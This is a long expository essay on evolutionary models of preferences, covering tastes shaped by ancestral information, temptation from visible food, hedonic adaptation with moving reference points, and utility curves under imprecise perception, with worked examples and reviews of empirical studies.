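The taste grows with the quality of the ancestral information. If the noise in s had a tenth of the variance, α would be ten times as large, and if s were pure noise, α would be zero. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a trek across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where rivers are more dangerous in total than polar bears because hikers meet many more of them. Hikers still worry more about the bears. Ancestral information about large carnivores is precise, and there are few good reasons to approach one. There are many good reasons to cross a river, however, and the person on the bank can best judge whether to do so. The same reasoning allows effort to feel harder or easier when the physical exertion is the same, as when ten kilometres seem shorter with a magnificent view than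 on the way to work.

Rayo and Robson changed their account of what determines the strength of a taste. The common view is that people like things in proportion to their contribution to fitness. In April 2013, Rayo and Robson called this view incomplete because the individual's ignorance of that contribution also matters. A year later, they called it inaccurate and said that ignorance determines the taste. The normal case supports a view between these two. A food whose value the individual fully knows needs no extra taste, but when signals are equally noisy, the amount of value the individual misses still tends to be larger for better foods.

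### Different kinds of ignorance, and how to test for them

In Robson and Robalino's example, the creature starts out knowing nothing and learns only from its own births, so it would learn more if it lived longer or could watch its neighbours. Rayo and Robson's individual lacks s but otherwise makes perfect statistical inferences. In the normal case it halves t because it knows how noisy t is and how much σ varies among foods. Selection must have supplied this background knowledge, which is the kind that Samuelson and Swinkels think selection cannot easily supply.

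The difference matters less than it seems if the individual always makes the same mistake. An individual that took t at face value would choose x = t and have an expected fitness of zero. A stronger taste, sx − x², would return its choice to (s + t)/3 and its expected fitness to 1/3. But a taste cannot correct a response to noise that changes from one occasion to the next, so the agent who trusts a meaningless signal about q still loses fitness after selection has given it the best y.

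In both models the individual draws no conclusions from its tastes, though a creature that understood where its cravings came from could use them as evidence. If the individual in the normal case inferred s from its craving and still felt the craving, it would count the ancestral signal twice. It would choose (5s + 2t)/9 and have an expected fitness of about 0.30, less than it would get by following its tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels doubt that our ancestors regularly reasoned this way. A modern person can, and they suggest that someone who feels uneasy about a business deal should treat the unease as information.

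They also make a prediction about fear. Suppose that a person who crosses a swamp full of poisonous snakes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bite, which is always fatal, and that those who aren't bitten notice nothing wrong. Suppose also that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once. But someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe and crosses it a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance of dying, whereas someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe usually gets sick once and stops eating it. Inborn fear should therefore attach to dangers that tend to kill people before they can learn to avoid them, and people do fear snakes more than mushrooms.

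Samuelson and Swinkels already knew that people fear snakes when they devised the example, so it is a weak test. A proper test would rank many dangers by how quickly a survivor could have learned about them, and only then measure how much people fear each one. The more general prediction that tastes are stronger where information is poorer is hard to refute, because Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case with the opposite pattern. They also treat the existence of a taste as a sign that people process information imperfectly, but this cannot support the model unless someone measures the processing errors separately. Vromen's objection that Robson offers no evidence about the problems our ancestors faced applies here too.

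Rayo and Robson measure an individual's autonomy as its response to local information divided by the response it would show if it cared only about fitness. In the normal case this is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or two-thirds. The measure does not depend on how the utility function is written, which is useful because many utility functions lead to the same choices. But estimating it requires knowing how actions affect fitness, and predicting it requires knowing how precise the ancestral information was, which nobody can observe directly.

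The difference between the two models would be easier to test. An experimenter could give animals a cue that resembles useful information about food but has never predicted anything. Rayo and Robson's individual would ignore the cue because it knows how informative its local signals are, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels's agent would keep responding, and only its appetite would limit the harm.

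## Temptation: why food within reach is harder to refuse

In the models so far, the taste for food is fixed, so a steak adds the same utility whether it is on a plate or still has to be hunted. Yet people who leave cashews alone in the pantry will finish them when the bowl is on the table, and those who resist often feel worse for having seen it. Samuelson and Swinkels devote the second half of their paper to such preferences, in which utility depends on options a person could take but doesn't. They call this choice-set dependence.

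Under choice-set dependence, vegetables give less satisfaction when chips are also available than they would alone. A change in what someone chooses is not enough to show this, because a person who eats vegetables when there is nothing else, and chips when there are chips, may simply like chips more.

### One taste for two decisions

Herds change their routes and hunters change their methods within a few years, much faster than selection can respond. But a hunter can observe these changes, so when she concludes that a trip is unusually dangerous, she is probably right. The probability of famine, by contrast, has been fairly stable over evolutionary time, and a run of good years is weak evidence about the next one. So if a person who has eaten well for a decade concludes that she can safely skip the steak in front of her, her conclusion is much less reliable.

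A strong taste for steak would send an agent on hunts it rightly thinks too dangerous, while a weak one would let it pass up food it needs. As in the previous section, the agent accepts an option when its estimate of the advantage plus its taste for food is positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it judges hunts correctly on average but undervalues food at hand by 0.2, and that it estimates the advantage of a hunt and of a steak within reach at −0.1 each. It should refuse the hunt but eat the steak, whose true advantage averages +0.1. Any single taste adds the same amount to both estimates, so the agent accepts both or refuses both, and either way makes one mistake.

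To count the errors, suppose hunts and meals at hand are equally common and the agent's estimates are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Taste for food | Hunts wrongly undertaken | Meals wrongly refused | Loss in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 0, with a penalty of 0.2 for leaving visible food | 0% | 0% | 0 |

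The best single taste is 0.1, which splits the errors between the two decisions. The penalty for leaving food uneaten removes these errors, though mistakes caused by imperfect signals remain. An agent that loses 0.2 by leaving a steak uneaten will eat whenever its estimate is above −0.2, which is exactly when eating is worthwhile. Its hunting doesn't change, because an agent that stays at home has no steak to leave. If the type with the penalty succeeds about half the time, it grows about 1 per cent faster than the type with the best single taste, and would rise from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 460 generations.

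Selection could instead attach separate utilities to the parts of a hunt, such as a dislike of exertion and a fear of predators. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that it does some of this, but they think ways of getting food change too quickly for selection to keep up. But the sight and smell of food are dependable signs that the decision is about eating rather than hunting. Samuelson and Swinkels call an option salient if it stimulates the senses reliably enough for selection to tie a utility to it. A sizzling steak is salient, unlike one in the grocer's freezer.

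They prove that the best penalty is zero only if the true break-even point falls at the same estimate in both situations. In the example, that point is 0 for hunts and −0.2 for food at hand. Since people learn about hunts and about hunger in different ways, the two points would match only by chance.

### How strong the penalty should be

The penalty for leaving food that is in view depends on how much people know about the food relative to how much its value varies, so there can be a penalty even when they know its value exactly. In one of the paper's examples, the agent sees its exact chance of success if it accepts, both for hunts and for food at hand. If it refuses, it succeeds half the time, but its signal about this is noise. The chance of success from a hunt ranges from 1/8 to 1, while for food at hand it ranges only from 3/8 to 3/4. Both average 9/16, so accepting is slightly better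 on average. The best taste for food is 1/8, with a penalty of 1/4 for leaving food that is in view. Exact information is worth less for food at hand because the food's value is never far from average.

If both ranges shift down so that accepting is usually slightly worse, the signs reverse, and the agent should have a distaste of 1/8 and get a bonus of 1/4 for leaving the visible food. Spoiled meat might be a real example, though the paper doesn't include one.

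The penalty can also grow when only the information about hunting improves. In a second example, accepting succeeds half the time on average and refusing only one time in six. The agent's signal about food at hand is worthless, so it should always eat what is in front of it, which takes a total push of at least 1. If its signal about hunts is also worthless, a taste of 1 works for both decisions and no penalty is needed. If the hunting signal is perfect, the best taste falls to 2/3, and a penalty of 1/3 is needed to bring the total push toward food at hand back to 1. Extending the formula in the paper's appendix to the cases in between implies that the penalty is useful only when the hunting signal is genuine more than two-thirds of the time.

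In a third example, the agent knows relatively more about hunts, yet its decisions about hunts need correction and its decisions about food at hand don't. As before, only errors close to indifference matter. The model therefore doesn't require visible food to be tempting. Samuelson and Swinkels expect temptation to be the usual result because people tend to be better at judging how to get food than whether to eat it, and because food is usually in view when they decide whether to eat. They add that selection also shapes which options are salient, and that making options salient improves fitness most where judgement is poor.

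### Conflict by design

Suppose the agent puts its chance of success at 0.6 if it skips the cashews and 0.5 if it eats them. With no cashews in sight, its expected utility is 0.6. With the bowl on the table, eating gives 0.5, and leaving the nuts gives 0.4 after the penalty of 0.2. The agent would most like the bowl to be elsewhere, but if the bowl is on the table, it would rather eat the nuts than leave them. Samuelson and Swinkels report the same ranking in people who say "Let's put these cashews away before we spoil our dinner".

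The conflict remains when the agent resists. If it believes that eating would cut its chance of success to 0.3, it leaves the nuts and gets 0.4, but it would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid seeing them. A dieter certain to keep to her diet may therefore still avoid the steakhouse. This can happen without any time passing, unlike the reversals that come from weighting the present too heavily. Other economists, including Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in 2001, had already modelled how resisting temptation lowers utility. Samuelson and Swinkels wanted to explain why it would.

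They answer that the discomfort is how the correction works. Fitness in the model depends only on what the agent does, and the penalty leads it to act in ways that raise fitness. The agent may wish it had never entered the restaurant, but this regret doesn't reduce its number of descendants.

An agent that can plan can escape the correction. In the first case above, the agent thinks eating lowers its chance of success by 0.1, but it really raises it by 0.1 on average. If the agent hides the cashews, it is more comfortable but less fit. The paper derives the best penalty for an agent that can't choose which situation it is in, and only afterwards lets the agent choose. The penalty would have been useful to our ancestors only if they couldn't easily keep food out of their own sight.

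### Overeating as a relic of scarcity

The more familiar explanation of overeating is mismatch, meaning that an evolved taste served fitness in past surroundings but no longer does. Our ancestors were often short of food, so those with large appetites for fat and sugar did well, and their descendants now live near supermarkets. Samuelson and Swinkels agree that this explains why many people struggle not to eat too much. Their example of an impulse that a modern person should resist is the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter.

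Samuelson and Swinkels point out that willpower gets harder to exert as a person moves from buying a food to serving it and then to having it in front of her. Mismatch explains this less well than it explains why people want so much food, because a large appetite for cashews should apply equally to cashews in the pantry and cashews within reach.

The two explanations can both be true. In the example with hunts and steaks, suppose that famine disappears and the agent's estimates of food at hand become correct. The penalty of 0.2, which once corrected an error, then makes the agent eat on 20 per cent of the occasions when food is in front of it and it should refuse. This lowers its success rate on such occasions by 2 percentage points on average. The explanations differ about the past. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, our ancestors also felt torn in front of food, even while they lived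 in the surroundings that had shaped their tastes.

### What experiments with visible food can show

The most direct experiments vary the distance to food. *Effect of snack-food proximity on intake in general population samples* (Hunter, Hollands and colleagues, 2018) reports two randomised trials with members of the public from around Cambridge, who believed they were in a study of relaxation. During a ten-minute break, each person sat alone with magazines and a kilogram of M&Ms in a glass bowl, either 20 or 70 centimetres from their right arm. In the first trial, with 159 people, 63.3 per cent took some from the near bowl and 53.8 per cent from the far one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, with 246 people, the figures were 70.7 and 57.7 per cent, and chance is a less likely explanation. Among those who took any, distance made no clear difference to the amount.

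The gap in the first trial grows to 63.9 against 39.3 per cent if we leave out the 37 people who moved the bowl, but this comparison is misleading. All 19 people who moved the distant bowl ate from it, so leaving them out removes only eaters from that group.

Neither trial isolates the penalty. People rated the far bowl as clearly more effort to reach but not as reliably less noticeable, and in the first trial the average noticeability ratings were identical. Someone with an ordinary, fixed taste for chocolate would also eat less when it took more effort to get. The larger body of evidence has the same problem. Cochrane's 2019 systematic review of randomised trials, *Altering the availability or proximity of food, alcohol, and tobacco products*, pooled 12 studies with 1,098 participants and found that people ate 0.6 of a standard deviation less of a food when it was placed further away. The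 reviewers had low confidence in this figure, and the effect was larger in the studies most at risk of bias.

A later trial offered two foods at once, which comes closer to testing whether an unchosen option spoils the chosen one. Hunter, Hollands and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of proximity of healthier versus less healthy foods on intake*, gave 248 people a bowl of raisins and a bowl of M&Ms, each near or far. Raisins were eaten by 61.3 per cent of people with the M&Ms near and 58.1 per cent with them far. We might expect the first figure to be lower if visible chocolate made raisins less satisfying. However, people could eat both, so nobody had to give up one for the other.

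Moving the M&Ms farther away cut the share of people who ate them from 71.0 to 48.4 per cent when the raisins were close, but only from 65.6 to 62.9 per cent when the raisins were far away. The difference between these effects narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, it looks more like convenience than temptation, since a nearby snack makes a distant one less worth reaching for.

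In *Pavlovian Processes in Consumer Choice*, Bushong, King, Camerer and colleagues (2010) held the effort of getting the food more nearly constant by asking people to bid for it, under auction rules that gave them no reason to understate what an item was worth to them. People bid 40 to 61 per cent more for real items than for the same items shown as text or pictures. According to Caltech, the researchers' university, the extra value disappeared when a sheet of plexiglass stood between hungry bidders and the food. American Scientist's *Brains Like To Keep It Real* notes that the plexiglass kept bidders from smelling the food as well as from reaching it.

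A penalty for leaving food uneaten would produce roughly this result, because a person who will suffer for going without should pay more to avoid it. But a bid measures only the difference in value between having the food and not having it, so an extra pleasure in eating visible food would lead to the same bids as a penalty for leaving it. The researchers also found a premium of about 50 per cent for trinkets from the university bookshop. Trinkets have nothing to do with famine, so neither an appetite left over from scarcity nor a misjudged risk of hunger directly explains this premium. The researchers suggest that people have an automatic impulse to make contact with any appealing thing within reach.

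The size of the premium is uncertain too. *How Digital Food Affects Our Analog Lives*, a review of research on food photography, cites another experiment in which people would pay only 6 per cent more for real food than for images of it. It also cites a meta-analysis with 3,300 participants in which pictures and real food had equal effects on later eating. A picture could trigger a penalty tied to a sensory stimulus, but the penalty would then no longer distinguish food that can be eaten from food that can't.

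Cues also make animals eat when they aren't hungry. Kanoski and Boutelle (2022), in *Food cue reactivity*, describe this in people and rodents, and *A Cognitive Profile of Obesity and Its Translation into New Interventions* reports that sated rats ate more of their ordinary chow in places where they had previously eaten tastier food. This could be because an animal's judgement that it can skip a meal has little influence on whether it eats, but it fits equally well with an appetite that evolved for scarcity in an animal now surrounded by reminders of food. The rats also learned their response within their own lifetimes, whereas in Samuelson and Swinkels's model natural selection determines what is salient.

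An experiment could isolate the penalty by finding people who reliably refuse a food and asking what they would pay to keep it out of sight. If their tastes were fixed in the ordinary way, they would have no reason to pay anything. Payment would show that unchosen options affect utility, but not that the effect evolved to correct poor judgement. To show that, researchers would have to compare many goods and find larger penalties for those our ancestors misjudged most when they had them at hand. Researchers could also study people who still live with a real risk of famine, since under a pure mismatch account these people would have little reason to feel torn over food that is good for them.

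## Happiness that returns to its usual level

People who get a pay rise or a flat with a view tend to enjoy it for a while and then feel much as they did before, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Similarly, a year of better dinners can make a person less happy with an ordinary one. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, a draft of an article published in 2007, trace this adaptation to two limits of the brain. It can produce only so much happiness, and it cannot register very small differences in happiness.

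### Where the best happiness function jumps

A forager goes out to collect fruit. Her haul is

y = a + z,

where a is the haul she can expect from what she decides to do and z is luck, which averages zero. A better route raises a, and so does more effort. Once she has the fruit she feels happiness V(y), and she picks the action from which she expects the most happiness. As in the earlier foraging models, she values the fruit and works out the route for herself. Foragers who bring home more fruit leave more descendants, so selection favours whichever function V leads to the largest a.

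Rayo and Becker assume that V has a highest and a lowest possible value, which we can call 1 and 0. They also assume that the forager cannot rank two actions if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount ε. She therefore chooses at random among all actions within ε of the best.

The two limits matter only in combination. If happiness had no bounds, selection could make V so steep that even a tiny difference in fruit produced a large difference in happiness. If the forager could feel every difference in happiness, any V that rose with fruit would work, however flat. With both limits, V can be steep only over a short range of hauls, so selection favors a V that is steep where it helps most. Similarly, the pupil widens in the dark so that differences in faint light become visible.

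To find the best V, compare the forager's best action with the worst one that she still confuses with it. The difference in expected happiness between them is

∫ V(y) [f(y | best) − f(y | worse)] dy,

where f is the probability density of each haul. Selection gains by making this difference as large as possible, because then the forager stops confusing the two actions. V should therefore be 1 at every haul that is more likely after the best action and 0 at every haul that is more likely after the worse one. If luck has a single most likely value, the two densities cross only once, somewhere between their peaks. The best V is 0 below the crossing and 1 above it.

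As ε shrinks, the worst action that the forager still confuses with the best one gets closer to it, and the crossing approaches the haul expected from the best action. This expected haul is the reference point, r. The forager feels as good as she can if she brings home more than r and as bad as she can if she brings home less.

Suppose luck, z, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If happiness jumps at r, the expected happiness from an action is the probability that a + z exceeds r. This probability rises with a at a rate equal to the height of the bell curve at a − r. The rate is 0.40 per unit when the forager does her best and r is right, but only 0.05 when r is two units off. The table also shows how much expected fruit the forager can lose without noticing if ε is 0.05.

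| Happiness function | Response per unit of expected fruit | Largest loss she cannot notice |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at the right place | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Straight line from three units below that place to three above | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Jump two units too low | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Jump two units too high | 0.05 | Any loss |

The last two rows differ because a forager whose reference point is too low can still notice a large drop in her haul. If her reference point is two units too high, even her best action makes her happy only 2 per cent of the time. No other action can be more than 0.05 worse, so she cannot tell the actions apart.

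People's happiness isn't limited to 0 and 1, and Rayo and Becker show that a smoother curve is best if extreme feelings harm the body. They suppose that departing from a neutral level V₀ does harm equal to |V − V₀|ⁿ/n. For large n, this harm is tiny close to the neutral level and rises very steeply further out. When n is 2, the best V is a straight line through the reference point. When n is 4, happiness departs from neutral by the cube root of the distance from the reference point, so the curve is steepest there and flattens on both sides. As n grows, the curve approaches the jump.

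There is some direct evidence for these limits. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, cite work showing that neurons in the brain's pleasure centres fire faster as electrical stimulation increases, but only up to a point. They also cite a 1999 study of monkeys by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, in which neurons responded to how a reward ranked among those on offer rather than to its absolute value. We would expect both findings if V were bounded and adjustable, but they do not show that the adjustment evolved to reduce mistakes.

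### A bonus for passing a target

A firm that cannot see how hard its salesman works has nearly the same problem as selection. Suppose the firm can pay him a bonus of anywhere from nothing to 1,000 dollars, and his sales depend on his effort and on normally distributed luck, as the fruit did. The bonus scheme that responds most sharply to his effort pays the full 1,000 dollars when his sales exceed the amount expected from the effort the firm wants, and nothing otherwise.

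Now suppose the salesman could ease off, giving up one unit of expected sales to save himself trouble worth 200 dollars to him. With the right target, he would lose 341 dollars of expected bonus, so he keeps working. If the target is two units too low, he eases off, because he will probably pass it anyway and would lose only 136 dollars. If it is two units too high, he also eases off, because he will probably miss it anyway and would lose only 21 dollars.

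*Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2004), an earlier draft, models an individual who chooses how much effort to exert. Effort uses up resources that could have gone to something else. The best happiness function again jumps at the output expected from the chosen effort. The forager in the later draft has no wish to slack and only makes small errors. The mathematics is still almost the same, because she may choose an action she can't distinguish from the best one, just as the individual in the earlier draft may choose one that takes less effort.

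Rayo and Becker also compare the bonus to a statistical test of whether the salesman worked hard. The firm withholds the bonus when his sales are more likely to have come from slacking than from hard work. A good test uses all the relevant evidence, including his colleagues' sales, which can show whether the whole region had a bad year. This is why the model also predicts that people compare themselves with their peers.

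### Why the reference point moves

The return a forager can expect from her best action changes over the years as the weather shifts and her skill grows or fades. If her reference point stayed fixed, it would soon be two units off, and most of her actions would feel alike.

How far the reference point should move depends on how long luck lasts. If a lucky find carries over in full, because the forager has discovered a grove that will keep bearing, the reference point should equal last year's haul, which is the best available forecast of this year's. If only half of the luck carries over, the reference point should lie halfway between last year's haul and the haul she would expect without any luck. If none of it carries over, last year's haul doesn't help predict this year's, and the reference point should not depend on it.

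In each case, the output of a forager who does her best differs from her reference point only by this year's new luck. If good and bad luck are equally likely, she is happy half the time, so her average happiness is one half whether she usually brings home 10 units or 100. Rayo and Becker point out that many languages link the word for happiness to the word for luck.

A lasting change in the haul therefore affects happiness only temporarily. Suppose the haul has been 10 for years, then rises to 15 and stays there, apart from luck with a standard deviation of 1. If the reference point equals last year's haul, the forager is almost certain to be happy in the first year and has an even chance of being happy each year after that. Adaptation is slower if the reference point is the average of the last four years. Her expected happiness then stays close to 1 for three years, falls to 0.89 in the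 fourth and returns to 0.5 in the fifth.

A forager who understood this might be tempted to hold back, since a small haul this year lowers her reference point for next year. Rayo and Becker show that whether she gains depends on how the reference point is set. If it mechanically follows past hauls, each unit she holds back lowers her expected happiness by 0.40 this year and raises it by 0.40 next year. If she values next year's happiness at 95 per cent of this year's, she loses 0.02 per unit, so with ε at 0.05 she could hold back two units without noticing that this made her worse off. If the reference point instead follows what she could have achieved, holding back does not lower it.

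Rayo and Becker suggest that people may be unaware of how they adapt, and they cite psychologists' findings that people underestimate how much they do. Their forager cares only about the happiness she gets directly from her current task, so she has no reason to think about next year's reference point. Robson and Samuelson ask what happens when one choice affects both this year and the next.

### Choosing by a pleasure that will fade

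Robson and Samuelson borrow from psychology the distinction between decision utility, the value that guides a choice, and experienced utility, the satisfaction a person gets after choosing. If someone takes a job expecting to love it and then finds it merely all right, her decision utility was higher than her experienced utility. Psychologists often treat this gap as an error that people should learn to correct.

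In Robson and Samuelson's model, a person makes a choice in each of two periods, and the first choice affects her fitness in both. She has bounded happiness and cannot feel small differences, as before. Consider a forager who settles in one of two valleys. The good valley yields 3 units of fitness in the first year on average, and the poor one yields 1. In the second year she makes a fresh choice that can add 2 units on average in either valley. Luck in each year has a standard deviation of 1. (These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the effect that a good first year has on her health in the second.)

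When she picks a valley, the best reference point is the total she can expect from choosing well in both years, which is 5. Her chance of reaching it is 50 per cent in the good valley and 8 per cent in the poor one. She can easily feel this difference, so she goes to the good valley.

After the first year, the reference point has to change. The forager's total so far is known, so the best reference point for her second choice is that total plus 2. Whether she ends up happy then depends only on the second year's luck. Her chance is one half in either valley, so the good valley is no more likely to make her happy than the poor one would have been.

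She was still right to choose it, because she gained 2 units of fitness. Her forecast of her own feelings was wrong but useful. If she had known that both valleys would leave her equally happy, she would have had no reason to prefer either and would have ended up in the poor one half the time. Robson and Samuelson conclude that selection would favour people who do not foresee how they will adapt.

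The model also predicts that people will overestimate how happy success will make them and how unhappy failure will make them. Suppose the forager imagines a total of 6, one unit above her reference point. Her decision utility is 1, but people who reach 6 are happy at the end only 76 per cent of the time, because part of their success came in the first year and they are already used to it. People who reach only 4 expected that total to make them miserable, but 24 per cent of them are happy.

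A person who did foresee her adaptation could make a different mistake. In an example from Robson and Samuelson, an investment of size x costs x² now and returns 2x later. Suppose any loss in the first period is repeated in full in the second, so the total cost is 2x². The best investment is one half, which adds 0.5 to fitness. Someone who knows she will get used to the first loss ignores it, invests the maximum of 1, and gains nothing. Robson and Samuelson therefore expect people trained to attend to their future feelings to look more patient. Researchers could test this, but a rise in patience would also fit the simpler idea that the training makes people think harder about the future.

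### What people expect of California

Robson and Samuelson open their paper with a study of whether sunshine makes people happy. In *Does living in California make people happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) asked 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of someone like themselves in one of the two regions. Students in both regions were equally satisfied with their own lives, but those who rated someone else expected Californians to be more satisfied. They also rated the climate as more important for a person in the other region than for a person in their own.

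Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion. When people compare two places, they give too much weight to the differences that stand out, such as the weather, which affects daily life less than they expect. This explanation is based on attention and does not require a reference point.

The study fits the evolutionary model only loosely. The students were not choosing where to live, and nobody followed them through a move, so the study measured neither decision utility in the strict sense nor adaptation over time. Their error was also about other people's happiness and did not guide any choice of their own. Selection might have produced a general habit of overrating new circumstances, which might extend to judgments about other people. A closer test would ask people how happy they expect to be after a move, then ask how happy they are once they have settled in.

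### How far people adapt in panel studies

*Biological welfare economics* (Burnham and Phelan, 2023) treats the return to a personal baseline of happiness as universal. It relies on a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, which compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners were not reliably happier than the controls, but the accident victims were clearly less happy, which hardly supports the paper's description of their adaptation as almost complete. Brickman's team also questioned each person only once, so they could not tell how happy anyone had been before.

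Panel studies avoid this problem by asking the same people the same questions every year. Since 1984, the German Socio-Economic Panel has asked thousands of people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. In 2003, Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener used 15 years of its data, covering more than 24,000 people, to study marriage. On average, people became somewhat more satisfied around the time of the wedding and then drifted back towards their earlier level. But individuals differed widely. Those who reacted strongly at first were still far from their starting point years later, and many people's satisfaction moved in the opposite direction to the one that adaptation predicts.

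In 2004 the same four researchers studied unemployment, again using 15 years of the German data. Satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs, and on average it recovered only partly, even after they found work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell as people unemployed for the first time. In a later analysis of twenty years of the panel, the group could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child, but found little sign that men adapted to unemployment.

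The evidence on disability is less favourable to a fixed baseline. A 2007 study by Lucas followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in a British panel for shorter periods. Their satisfaction dropped by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, using the same British survey, estimated in 2008 that people recover 30 to 50 per cent of the initial loss, depending on how severe the disability is. Estimates of adaptation therefore depend partly on the statistical method.

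People seem to get used to money. Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-De New and Robert MacCulloch studied 7,812 Germans between 1984 and 2000, comparing changes in income with changes in job status. In the year of the change, a rise of one standard deviation in status went with as much extra happiness as a rise of about half a standard deviation in income. Averaged over five years, it took a rise of 2.85 standard deviations in income to match the same rise in status. The benefit of income faded within four years, but there was no clear sign that the benefit of status did. Such fading is one proposed explanation of the Easterlin paradox, the observation that average happiness rises little as countries grow richer.

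All these studies measure overall satisfaction with life, whereas V in the model is the feeling that follows a particular result. A person who has adapted may also mean something different by a rating of 7 than she did before.

### What incomplete adaptation does to the model

Rayo and Becker's model allows for incomplete adaptation. If luck usually fades, the reference point should move only part of the way towards recent results. Suppose it moves 80 per cent of the way and a person suffers a permanent loss of two units. Her reference point falls by 1.6, so she stays 0.4 below it, and her chance of being happy settles at 34 per cent instead of 50.

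The model is therefore compatible with a lasting drop in satisfaction, provided that similar setbacks were usually temporary for our ancestors. But without separate evidence of how long different setbacks lasted, it can fit any degree of adaptation the panel studies find. It does imply that people should adapt most fully to the changes that last longest, because the past is the best guide to those changes.

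Disability fits this prediction poorly. A lasting disability is about as persistent as a change can be, yet people adapt to it less than to marriage. Unemployment is also hard to explain. If people's reference point falls while they are out of work, an ordinary wage should exceed it when they find a job, leaving them happier than they were before they lost work. In the German data they were less satisfied. They may have found worse jobs or feared losing the new ones, which would make the finding compatible with the model, but neither reason is part of the model.

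One possible repair is to let different goods have different adaptation rules, which Rayo and Becker mention but do not develop. Burnham and Phelan describe a girl born unable to feel pain who, as a toddler, permanently scratched a cornea and cracked most of her teeth by chewing on plastic toys. An injured person whose pain faded completely after a few months would face the same danger, since she has to protect the injury every day. Selection may therefore have kept some feelings from adapting. If so, people should adapt less to chronic pain than to a loss of income, and less to a painful disability than to an equally limiting painless one. Panel studies with good medical records could test this.

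### Whether happiness measures welfare

If people return to the same level of happiness whatever they have, it is unclear what their happiness shows about how well their lives are going. Burnham and Phelan argue that it shows very little. They see happiness as a tool that evolved to influence behaviour in ways that help genes replicate, rather than to benefit the person who feels it. They use this argument to criticise welfare economics, which judges policies by how far they satisfy people's preferences, often measured by how much people would pay.

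Some of Burnham and Phelan's examples involve adaptation. A buyer expects more from a new car than she will get, so the price she is willing to pay overstates how much she will enjoy it. In other examples, pleasure differs from benefit. Women choose to have children despite the intense pain of labour, although Burnham and Phelan find no evidence that parents are happier than other people. Heroin produces extraordinary pleasure, but almost everyone thinks taking it is unwise. They believe that even addicts would be better off if everyone forgot how to make fentanyl.

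They offer no substitute and say biology cannot provide one. They would keep the economists' figures only to predict how hard people will resist a policy. The price of rhino horn, which can exceed 100,000 dollars a kilogram, is a good guide to the cost of stopping poachers, but it doesn't show whether the rhinoceros is worth saving.

Burnham and Phelan's argument is strongest against treating a person's choices as proof of what is good for her, and weaker against the claim that felt happiness matters. Selection shaped happiness for its effect on descendants, but happiness may still have value to those who feel it. Burnham and Phelan warn against judging a thing good because it is natural, and the same warning applies to judging it worthless because of its origin. Their view that addicts would be better off without fentanyl also assumes some standard of a good life, which they never state.

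Ng (1995), an economist who proposed a science of animal welfare, takes felt happiness as the standard and defines welfare as enjoyment minus suffering. On this definition, the evolutionary origin of feelings helps to work out which animals have them but is irrelevant to whether those feelings count. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven also defends happiness as a goal. In Cato Unbound's *Happiness as a Signal of Good Fit with Human Nature* (2007), he argues that happiness improves health, creativity and citizenship. In the same exchange, Will Wilkinson objects that happiness is only one value among many and that no one knows for sure what it is.

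Robson and Samuelson disagree with the psychologists who want people to choose by experienced utility. In their model, choosing this way can only lower fitness. They add that nobody has a moral duty to maximise fitness, but that giving up fitness as a goal is no reason to adopt experienced utility instead.

In Rayo and Becker's model, the timing of income can affect happiness even when the total is the same. Suppose the reference point follows last year's income, and two workers have the same lifetime earnings. One has a flat income, and the other's rises by half a unit a year. With luck as before, the first is happy 50 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent. On Ng's definition, a tax that shifted income from youth to old age could make people better off without making anyone richer. Rayo and Becker note that this gain would disappear if people's reference points anticipated the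 rise.

Felt happiness is a more useful measure than the simplest version of the model implies, because panel studies show that people do not adapt completely to everything. If they did, researchers could not use satisfaction surveys to tell a lasting harm from a trivial one. People adapt much less to disability and unemployment than to income, so someone who accepts Ng's definition has a reason to spend more on preventing job losses than on raising incomes that are already comfortable. But under that definition, a loss stops counting once a person has got used to it, even if she would still pay a great deal to undo it.

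## Why equal gains feel smaller: utility curves under imprecise perception

Rayo and Becker's forager has a single reference point and feels either as good or as bad as she can. If a creature can feel several levels of satisfaction, it does better with the steps between them in some places than in others. When most rewards are small, the steps should be closer together in that range, so that going from one berry to two feels like a larger gain than going from eleven to twelve. The utility curve flattens here because of imprecise perception, not the diminishing value of food described in the first section, so it would flatten even if every berry did the same good.

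### Where to put one threshold

Robson introduced the model in 2001 by comparing the creature to an engineer with a voltmeter. The engineer learns little about the voltage if she sets the range too high, because the needle doesn't move, or too low, because the needle jumps to the end of the scale.

Suppose a creature must choose between two options whose values lie between 0 and 1, where value means the fitness an option brings. Both values come independently from the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that a value falls below x. The creature perceives only whether each value is above or below a threshold x. If one is above and the other below, it chooses correctly. If both are on the same side, it tosses a coin and errs half the time. Its probability of error is therefore

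½F(x)² + ½(1 − F(x))².

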